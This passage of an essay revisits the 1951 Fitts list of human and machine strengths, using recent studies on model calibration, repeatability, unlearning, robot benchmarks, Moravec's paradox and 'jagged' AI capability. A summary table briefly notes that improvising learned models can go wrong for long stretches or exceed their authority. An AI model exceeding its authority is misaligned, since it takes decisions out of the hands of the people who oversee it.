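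Later reviews supported him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) also found a modest advantage for statistical methods. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same facts the same weight, while a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next.

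Meehl himself described the best case for the clinician. Suppose a formula predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a certain man will go to the cinema, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The controller's strange emergency is a similar case. But people have to recognize real exceptions without seeing them everywhere, and the studies give little reason to think clinicians do this well. The studies concern clinicians working without the formula, so they don't show how well doctors do with a model's help.

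Language models can take in many more kinds of information than Meehl's formulas, including a note about a broken leg, but they are less consistent. They are also often poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence clustered between 80 and 100% whether or not their answers were accurate.

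They also cite calibration errors above 70% for the first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. To calculate this kind of error, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. If group *b* contains *n*_b of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*_b and accuracy *a*_b, the error is

√[ Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × (*c*_b − *a*_b)² ].

A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 10% right has a calibration error of 80 percentage points. Errors of this kind can be larger on a very hard test than on an easy one, so the figure should not be applied to routine work.

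Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the way developers score models may encourage overconfidence. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. Answering then raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, that threshold is 75%.

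Margondai and colleagues conclude that human experts typically know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. They offer no test of experts and models on the same questions, and the measurements they cite are of models from 2025 or earlier. Models' overconfidence is a good reason to check their stated confidence against their record on the task, but it is weaker evidence that a person would do better.

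So for repeated predictions with known outcomes, the 1951 entry was doubtful within three years and is wrong now. The question is less settled for professional work that requires interpretation. Stanford HAI reports that models score between 60 and 90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, and considers the reliability these fields require a great challenge.

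Humans and machines are harder to compare at deciding what is worth having, because there is often no agreed answer to score them against. A model can set out the options and recommend one, and a better prediction of the collision risk would inform the decision. But how much delay passengers should accept for a slightly lower risk also depends on what they and the public value, and on who has the authority to decide for them.

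## The machine side of the 1951 list, item by item

The 1951 list includes five strengths of machines: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Conventional programs still generally beat people at all five. Learned models run on the same kind of hardware but have only some of these strengths.

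### Responding quickly and applying smooth force

In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), a conventional controller recalculated the robot arm's forces 200 times a second. A large language model is much slower, because each word of its answer takes billions of calculations. The arm travelled between jobs at 8 centimetres a second, so if a model took one second to reply, the arm would move 8 centimetres before the next command arrived. Small learned models can respond far faster, so the delay comes from the model's size rather than from learning. Engineers can let a large model choose the goal and leave the movement to a fixed controller.

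Exact movements are another difficulty. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 182 simulated robot tasks, and it completed 87. In a separate set of five tasks, it met every goal for picking up a cube, placing a sphere and stacking cubes, but none for inserting a peg or plugging in a charger. Both failed tasks required a close fit, though two tasks are too few to show that precision was the cause.

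On long jobs, large models are much faster than people. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the spreadsheets that junior auditors fill in when they check a company's accounts. The agents' median times ranged from 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors estimated the same work would take them 2 to 12 hours. Neither figure includes senior review or corrections.

Mol and colleagues used their robot arm to test the list's division of labour directly. The task imitated blending, in which a worker smooths damage out of a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. A screen lying flat served as the surface, with three black rectangles as the damage. The tool was at the end of the arm, which had handlebars. Pressing with less than 5 newtons did nothing. Above that, pressing harder removed damage faster, up to 40 newtons, which cleared a fully damaged point in two seconds.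 Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which the researchers called overblending.

Each of the 26 participants did five trials under each of four arrangements:

- The person positioned the tool and pressed.
- The person positioned the tool and the robot pressed.
- The robot positioned the tool and the person pressed.
- The robot did both, while the person watched and pushed a button if it strayed.

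When the robot positioned the tool for a person, its controller acted like a stiff spring, resisting with a force of 5 newtons if the tool was pushed one millimetre sideways off the path. The researchers measured time and overblending, and used questionnaires to ask about workload, acceptance, and how autonomous, competent, useful and engaged people felt.

The Fitts list favors a person for positioning, which takes perception and flexibility, and a machine for steady force. Participants overblended less with this division than when the roles were reversed, although the statistical evidence was modest (*p* = 0.04). The two divisions took about the same time. Participants found the Fitts division less tiring and less frustrating, and rated it more useful and satisfying than either the reverse or working by hand. But neither division was faster or led to fewer mistakes than working by hand.

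The robot working alone was the fastest. Mol and colleagues had tuned it to work near a person's physical limit and programmed it to stray at fixed points to give the supervisor something to catch. Participants accepted supervising the robot about as well as working by hand, but they felt less autonomous, useful and engaged.

So the list correctly picked the better of the two ways to split the functions between person and robot. But a designer who assigned each function to whichever was faster would probably have given both to the robot. The argument for having a person do the positioning is based largely on how the work felt in one short session with a simplified task.

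### Repeating routine work

Conventional programs produce the same output whenever they are given the same input, and some industries depend on this consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that US aviation rules require it of flight-critical software.

Part of the variation in a language model's answers comes from the random choice of words. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable word, yet its answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the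 batch affects the order in which it adds. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Operators can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software with a mode that keeps the order of addition the same for any batch size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports another cause, the reuse of stored calculations for the opening of a request. Answers could change when the server reused these calculations, but repeated exactly when the researchers sent requests one at a time and made the server calculate everything afresh.

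Even a perfectly repeatable model might answer differently when customers word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They found that models differed considerably in how well they handled rewording.

They also ran 15 models five times on each task in two collections, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service tasks. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models and improved only modestly across two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

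For a designer, the more useful figure is how often every attempt at the same task succeeds. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding an order, 20 times each. A program checked the final records, so a refund to the wrong customer counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues ran 45 audit tasks eight times each and counted a spreadsheet as a success only if it passed every check.

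| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Tasks on which every run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 65.8% | 31.1% |

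*Bank-World* (2026) reports similar results for 25 banking tasks. An Opus model succeeded in all eight attempts on six of the tasks in one setting and two in another.

The failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on each business task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so it must be very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A company could test each kind of task repeatedly and automate only those the model keeps completing. It would need many runs, because after 20 successes in a row the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

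AI models can already do some simple jobs reliably. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes two such tasks, removing duplicate records and retrying a request after a server error. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in all nine runs of each. GPT-4o, a much older model, also handled the server errors every time, but it removed the duplicates correctly in only four runs out of ten.

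These figures show that learned models are less dependable than a well-tested conventional program would be. People get tired and skip steps, and the figures don't show that they are more dependable than the models, because nobody asked clerks or auditors to do the same tasks eight or 20 times.

Where a program can do the routine work, the best use of a learned model may be to write that program. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method of calculating, for instance, how a structure responds to a load. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts would work was 96.5%, and that all three would work, 77.1%. Engineers who can test the results need only one working program. They can then run it repeatedly without changing it, so a conventional program does the repetitive work.

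### Storing briefly and erasing completely

A language model's context window comes close to the short-term memory of the 1951 machines. When the software starts a new conversation, the model no longer has the old text. Copies may survive in the operator's logs or in notes that an agent saved. Clearing a conversation also doesn't undo an agent's actions, such as issuing a refund. Li and colleagues therefore reset the databases before every run, so that one attempt could not affect the next.

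Information a model learned in training is much harder to erase. A hospital can delete a patient's diagnosis from a database because the diagnosis has its own record. In a language model, training spreads that information over many adjustable numbers that also help produce unrelated answers. The surest way to remove it is to train a new model on data that leaves out the diagnosis, which is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get nearly the same result by altering the existing model.

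One common approach continues the training with two aims. It increases the model's error *L*ᵣ on the material to remove, and keeps its error *L*ₖ low on a sample of material to preserve. The procedure adjusts the numbers to make

*L*ₖ − λ*L*ᵣ

as small as possible, where λ sets how much weight the removal gets. If λ is too small the diagnosis stays, and if it is too large the model gets worse at everything else.

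Testing the removal is difficult because a model can stop giving an answer while still containing the information. Testers start by rephrasing the question and asking it in other languages. They can also compare the model's error on the removed documents with its error on similar documents it never saw. An unusually low error on the removed documents suggests that traces remain. In a more demanding test, they retrain the model on half of the removed facts, chosen so that they give no clue to the other half. If the model then answers questions about the other half correctly too, it still contained those facts. Testers must also check that the model's other abilities are intact.

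No set of questions can establish that none of the erased information remains in a model. A designer who may later have to erase information should keep it in a database that the model retrieves from, where a conventional program can delete it.

### Deduction and computation

A language model without tools does arithmetic by writing out likely text, and any line of its working can contain a mistake. If it can call a calculator, the sums become as reliable as the calculator, but the model still has to choose what to calculate. When auditors examined the agents' spreadsheets for Huang and colleagues, they found tables to which an agent had added figures that did not belong in the column's total. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

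These small errors also add up. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.8% of the audit criteria on average. With about ten criteria per spreadsheet and independent errors, it would meet all of them about 65% of the time, close to the 69.2% that Huang and colleagues observed.

A proof checker does for deduction what a calculator does for arithmetic. It is a conventional program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. A model can make many wrong attempts without harm, because the checker rejects them. Google DeepMind's silver-medal olympiad entry worked this way in 2024. By 2026, models were also writing formally checked proofs of research results.

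The checker cannot verify that the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended. Suppose a careless translation limits a theorem to numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is trivially true and the checker will accept its proof. A person who knows what the theorem was meant to state still has to read the formal version, although that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

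Most engineering work comes with tests rather than proofs, and a model can pass nearly all of them and still be wrong. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChiProgramBench*, asked AI agents to rebuild 18 electronic circuits that they could operate but not look inside. The agents set the inputs, read the outputs and worked out the rules, using simulators and design software. Hidden tests then compared each copy with the original at every clock tick. A rebuilt image decoder, for example, might work on a steady stream of data but fail when the device receiving its output pauses.

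Across 432 attempts, agents passed every test 12.0% of the time when they knew only the anonymous pins, and 14.8% when they also knew what the circuit was for. Sixteen designs scored above 99% but still failed at least one test. The task mixes deduction with induction, since the agents had to discover the rules before they could apply them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than the other four models, so the overall figures understate the best systems' performance.

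### Doing many things at once

A conventional computer can monitor thousands of valves, and a company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, while people have nothing comparable. The advantage is greatest when the parts of the job are separate, as with a pile of unrelated invoices.

Running copies to check one another helps less than it might seem to. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 90% of the time, no better than one agent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model and found 61 cases on hard questions in which a model behaved consistently from run to run. The scoring marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, which leaves roughly 36 consistent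 failures. A high failure rate was expected, because the researchers had defined hard questions as ones that models usually got wrong. Still, these failures show that agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a right answer.

Errors also spread when agents use each other's work. Suppose 20 agents each write one part of a report from the same summary, and the summary is wrong 5% of the time. On average one part in 20 is wrong, as it would be if each agent made its own errors at that rate, but either all 20 parts are wrong or none are. When the summary is wrong, a reviewer who checks one part against the original documents will probably catch the problem, but without that check the entire report fails.

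A model can catch some errors in work it receives. Huang and colleagues gave models completed spreadsheets to review and correct. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, the number passing every check rose from 13 to 28 out of 45. Every model tested improved the average, but some spreadsheets got worse.

### Does the list need a third column?

The table below brings together all eleven items. "Ahead" and "behind" compare each kind of machine with people.

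| Ability | 1951 verdict | Conventional programs | Learned models | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light and sound | Humans | Ahead | Ahead | A suitable sensor and few enough false alarms |
| Perceiving patterns | Humans | Behind, unless someone can write the rule | Ahead on familiar sights and sounds, behind on some counting and spatial tasks in early 2026 | How closely the work resembles the training data |
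| Improvising | Humans | Behind | Capable, but can go wrong for a long time or exceed their authority | Whether someone can notice and stop them |
| Long-term storage and recall | Humans | Ahead in storage, behind in finding what an unfamiliar problem needs | Ahead in breadth, behind in learning on the job | Whether software saves past cases and retrieves them |
| Inductive reasoning | Humans | Behind | At least level with ordinary people in small closed worlds | Number of examples and how fixed the rules are |
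| Judgment | Humans | Level or ahead on repeated predictions | Unsettled for professional work, and often overconfident | Whether outcomes are known and people agree on the goal |
| Quick response and smooth force | Machines | Ahead | Small models can be fast, large ones are too slow for direct control | How much delay and error the task allows |
| Routine repetition | Machines | Ahead | Dependable on some tasks, erratic on others | How many successes in a row the work requires |
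| Brief storage and complete erasure | Machines | Ahead | Ahead for the context window, poor for what training stored | Where the information is |
| Deduction and computation | Machines | Ahead once someone has stated the problem | Error-prone alone, strong with a calculator or proof checker | Whether the formal problem is the right one |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Ahead | Ahead in volume, but copies share errors | Whether the parts are independent |

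A single machine column is now misleading because conventional programs are good at repetition but poor at improvising, while learned models can improvise but are often erratic at repetition. Someone who buys a language model for routine work after reading that machines are better at it is relying on evidence about a different kind of machine.

A third column fixes that mistake, but it still treats learned models as one group. A small network that steers a motor and a large language model differ too much in speed for one table entry to describe both, and GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 differ even on a task as simple as removing duplicates. Many working systems also belong in both machine columns, since a language model may call a calculator, a database and a proof checker within one job.

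Three columns are therefore most useful for dividing a function into smaller pieces. For refunds, a language model could read the customer's message and identify the order, a conventional program could calculate the amount and block anything above a limit, and a person could decide the exceptions. The designer would still have to test the particular model repeatedly on the company's own messages before settling on that division.

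## Moravec's paradox and what predicts machine difficulty

Testing every function on every new model is expensive, so designers would like a rule for predicting which functions will be hard for machines. The best-known candidate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox and usually shorten it to the claim that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and vice versa.

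Moravec explained it by evolution:

1. The large sensory and motor parts of the brain encode about a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we have not yet mastered it.
3. The old skills run without conscious effort. Picking up a cup therefore feels like nothing, while algebra feels hard.
4. So the effort we feel shows how well evolution prepared us for a task, and says little about how difficult the task is in itself.

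*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds a reason why the old skills are hard to program. It compares programming a robot to teaching the violin by explanation alone. We don't know consciously how we hold a pencil, so we can't write the instructions down.

If the paradox held, a list maker could sort functions without testing anything. People would keep the tasks a small child does without thinking, and machines would take those that require years of schooling. At an airport, for example, people would load the odd-shaped bags and machines would plan the departures. Applying this rule to the 1951 list would leave perception with humans and deduction with machines, but move inductive reasoning and judgment to machines. The result is nearly the opposite of what de Winter and Hancock's respondents believed.

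### Has anyone tested it?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, because programmers solve them easily, or to tasks that are hard for both, because researchers make no progress on them. They concentrate on tasks that people can do and machines can't yet, and on tasks that machines do so well that they are worth improving further, such as searching the web.

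This kind of selection could produce the whole effect. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four combinations, so that human difficulty tells us nothing about machine difficulty. Researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only five from each of the other two groups. With *a* and *d* as the numbers of tasks that are easy for both and hard for both, and *b* and *c* as the numbers in the two mixed groups, the correlation is

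(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

The correlation between human and machine difficulty is zero across all 100 tasks. Across the 60 that researchers discuss, it is (25 − 625)/900, or about −0.67, which would look like strong support for the paradox.

An older argument is that the selection happens in memory instead. People rarely remark that a computer can add 2 and 3, but they remember that a computer chess champion can't pick up a pawn. On this view, human and machine difficulty are poorly related rather than opposite, so knowing one tells us little about the other.

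Examples for all four combinations are easy to find:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling which of two photographs is brighter; tic-tac-toe; single-digit sums | Playing soccer; peeling an orange; tidying up in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying 1,000-digit numbers; chess; searching millions of documents | Picking next year's hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

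A designer has to deal with all four cases. When a function is easy for both humans and machines, the designer can choose between them on cost. When it is hard for both, asking which is better hides that neither is good, and it may be wiser to change the job so that less depends on which one does it.

The selection argument shows that the usual evidence for the paradox is weak, but it doesn't disprove the paradox. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of all tasks, and it is unclear what one would look like, since the number of easy sums alone is unlimited. But a hospital or an airport has a definite set of functions, so a designer could test the paradox there.

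Newman (2025) proposes in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that the better suited people are to a task, the longer machines will take to catch up. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess programs also beat every human, but by a much smaller margin, because chess also rewards a feel for patterns, which people have. The rule can only make predictions if we can judge how well suited people are to a task before machines can do it well, rather than deciding that people were bad at chess because a computer beat them.

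Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. These programs worked in closed worlds with complete rules but failed in open ones, where reasoning needs common sense. Abstract reasoning may depend on evolutionarily older skills that a machine would also need.

He blames the paradox for two opposite mistakes. People who think reasoning is easy for machines are alarmed because they expect success at chess to carry over to running a company or a government. People who think physical skills are hard for machines take false comfort and see no need to prepare for robots. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until the accuracy of object recognition rose sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but they needed graphics processors to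 work. A factory that reserved visual inspection for people in 2010 because of the paradox would have had very little warning of the change.

Narayanan would prefer that we stop predicting breakthroughs and use the years between a breakthrough and its wide adoption to adapt. Waymo, for instance, began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The advice is reasonable for governments, but it helps less with a control room that has to last 20 years, because its designer must guess what machines will be able to do.

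### What robots can do

Robots provide the most direct evidence, since under Moravec's paradox handling objects should be hardest for machines. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. Physical Intelligence then trained its general robot model further on examples of each task, using less than nine hours of examples for most tasks, and tested it on them.

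| Event | Hardest task completed within the rules | What prevented gold |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | Going through a self-closing door (gold) | |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out (silver) | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tool use | Using a key (gold) | |
| Fingertips | Picking up mock dog waste with a bag (silver) | The robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool |
| Wet and slippery | Washing a greasy pan (gold) | |

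On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The company tested its own product, but an outsider chose the tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) estimates that the robot was about five times slower than a person at using the key. The robot also turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

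The highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) give a much less encouraging figure, a 12% success rate for robots on "real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) lists folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. The body of the report traces the figure to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which the best team completed 12.4% of its runs. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Call for Participation* (2025) describes the test as a simulation, so no robot entered a home. The tasks are real only in the sense that survey respondents said they wanted robots to do them.

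The highlights contrast this 12% with 89.4% on RLBench, which is also a simulation but has short tasks. The gap therefore mostly reflects how long and varied the work is, rather than the difference between laboratory and home that the highlights imply. The winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), states that the contest did not test new tasks or unfamiliar kinds of objects. A real home would include both, so the same system would probably do worse there.

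The 12% is also out of date. For 2026 the organizers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up, which completed 41.2% of its runs. The new tasks might have been easier, so results on the original 50 make a better comparison. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% on those 50, though the system's developers ran that test themselves, on published versions of the tasks.

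Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, the 2025 winners, came ninth with an improved version of their old system, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). On the 50 original tasks, the share of goal conditions met, which gives credit for unfinished work, rose from 26.0% to 37.1%.

They also let the language model GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 tasks through software tools for observing and moving, an approach that Moravec's division between thought and movement would not suggest. Astra scored 63.9% on the same measure, compared with 10.8% for the model trained on robot data. The team chose those 14 tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the gap exaggerates its advantage. He and colleagues cite another Astra-based system that completed 37% of all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. It took more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation.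 Reasoning can evidently make up for some missing physical skill, but doing so is slow and very expensive.

Outside simulation, some physical skills are harder for robots than others. Moravec considered mobility hard for machines, but Rivière and Denain found that it was the most mature capability of autonomous robots, which were already delivering meals and carrying goods through warehouses. Moving around requires less precision than handling objects, since an error of 10 centimetres is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but too large when it grasps a glass.

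Robots handle objects well enough for commercial use where the objects and surroundings vary little. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. As of February 2026, no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

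*Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports a similar distinction from Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI. He pointed out that a robot skipping down a pavement touches only the ground, whereas one climbing stairs or picking up a bottle must constantly use vision to correct its movements. How much a task depends on contact with varied objects seems to predict its difficulty for robots better than whether a toddler can do it.

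### Three other predictors

Physical Intelligence reinterprets the paradox as a shortage of training data. People write a great deal about mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard web collections contain no robot actions or interaction with the physical world. For comparison, Physical Intelligence took an ordinary vision-language model that had never learned from robots and trained it for the Robot Olympics tasks, and it completed none of them.

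The BEHAVIOR results complicate this account, because scores rose sharply from one contest to the next even though both supplied 200 human demonstrations per task. Larchenko and colleagues had concluded that their 2025 model was undertrained, and spent most of their effort on training it for longer. The runner-up started from a model that had already learned to predict video. Counting only the examples of a task therefore leaves out how much computing was used to train on them and what the model learned elsewhere.

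One proposed predictor of machine difficulty is whether a program can check success. Narayanan suggests that machines got good at chess because they could play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately. Nothing can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Newman likewise thinks that whatever is easier to measure is easier to automate. Research mathematics fits this pattern, since proof checkers exist and models have advanced quickly in the field.

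But being able to check answers automatically is not enough to make a task easy for a machine. Narayanan's examples of hard problems include NP-complete ones, whose solutions are by definition quick to verify but may take impossibly long to find. An automatic check isn't always necessary either, because language models learned to write fluently from huge amounts of text, without any program that could grade an essay.

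**Missing early-childhood knowledge.** *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) argues that people build complex abilities on "core knowledge" of objects, actions, number, space and social relations, which they have before they can talk. Language models skipped this stage. GPT-4o came close to adults at understanding other people's intentions, which children manage at six or seven at the earliest. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three. Larger models were no better at it. These models are old, and Astra's success with household tasks suggests that newer ones may have gained some of the missing core knowledge.

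Perception is a good place to compare the predictors, because one part of it is largely solved and another was not in early 2026.

| Predictor | Naming objects in photographs | Tracing lines, counting blocks, picturing shapes in space |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the skill in evolution | Hard | Hard |
| Amount of training data | Easy once there are enough labelled photographs | Hard, because captions seldom describe such things |
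| Automatic checking | Easy, because the label gives the answer | Easy, because each question has one right answer |
| Early-childhood knowledge | Possible from appearance alone | Hard without a grasp of objects, number and space |
| What happened | Models passed the human baseline on ImageNet | People were well ahead in early 2026 |

Moravec's rule fails in the first column, and automatic checking fails in the second. The other two fit both columns, although fitting a known result is easy. They are also more alike than they look. Luo and colleagues think that today's kinds of model could acquire core knowledge, and propose generating large amounts of artificial training material to teach it. If that works, what models lack by not having a childhood is one particular kind of data. The finding that size did not help would then mean that more of the same text and pictures cannot replace that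 data.

A designer can use these predictors to decide what to test first. Suppose a bottling plant has a million labeled photographs of good and cracked bottles. Sorting the bottles by sight is a strong candidate for a machine, and the plant should test one now. Suppose a worker also finds rough edges by running a finger around the rim. Nobody has recorded what the finger feels, so the plant can expect to need that worker for longer. It should reconsider if someone starts selling a gripper that has learned from touch.

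## Uneven capability and failures that users cannot foresee

A model at a bottling plant may sort bottles better than the workers do on average, but it will still get some wrong, and people may not be able to predict which ones. A model has a jagged profile if it does well on some tasks and poorly on others that look similar.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024 to describe how leading language models could solve complex mathematics problems and still fail at very simple ones, such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. As O'Toole recounts in *Phrase* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to a 2023 paper he had co-written. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier", a boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond it. Karpathy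 answered that he might have come across the phrase before.

A list entry such as "analysis" covers tasks on both sides of that boundary. Suppose one fifth of an office's analyses are difficult for a model, which gets 40% of those right and 95% of the rest. A person gets 80% right on both kinds. The model averages 84%, so an office following a list would give it the whole function. If the person did the difficult fifth instead, 92% of the analyses would be right. But the office can divide the work this way only if it can tell which analyses belong to that fifth. For that it needs to know the model's local reliability, meaning how likely the model is to be right on a particular task.

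### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers first measured how well each consultant worked without help, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it.

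The study used two kinds of task, both close to the consultants' daily work. In one, they developed a new product and planned its launch, which involved generating ideas, analysing a market and writing persuasively. With GPT-4, they completed 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half at the start improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

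The other task was a brand strategy case, which the researchers chose because it lay outside GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), written when a journal formally published the study, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. On average, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

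GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis. They would probably have done better alone, since most of the group without AI solved the case. The overview didn't prevent the mistake, and nothing in GPT-4's answer showed that this task was different from the one where it had been so helpful.

Because the researchers chose the case for its difficulty, the 19 points measure how much harm misplaced trust can do on such a task, but not how often consultants face one. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might well find the clue. Later work has still found uneven effects elsewhere. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' average productivity, but by amounts that varied widely with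 the worker and the kind of problem.

### Gans's model: known points and gaps

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wanted to explain how a machine can be very good on average and still be hard to use. His model works as follows:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number.
2. The correct answer wanders at random along the line, in what mathematicians call Brownian motion. The difference between the answers to two tasks has an average of zero and a variance equal to the distance between them, so nearby tasks usually have similar answers.
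3. Training gives the machine the right answer at certain points, scattered at random with an average density of λ points per unit of length.
4. For a task between two of these points, the machine draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off its estimate.

If the task is at *x* and the nearest known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

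The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. The error at the midpoint is 0.5 when the gap has length 2, and it rises to 2 when the gap has length 8. The average error over a whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length. The user sees the machine's answer but not the known points, so an answer from the middle of a long gap looks just like a reliable one.

The average gap is 1/λ long. But long gaps take up more of the line, so a task at a random place is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The average gap a user experiences is therefore longer, and for randomly scattered points it is twice as long, 2/λ. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

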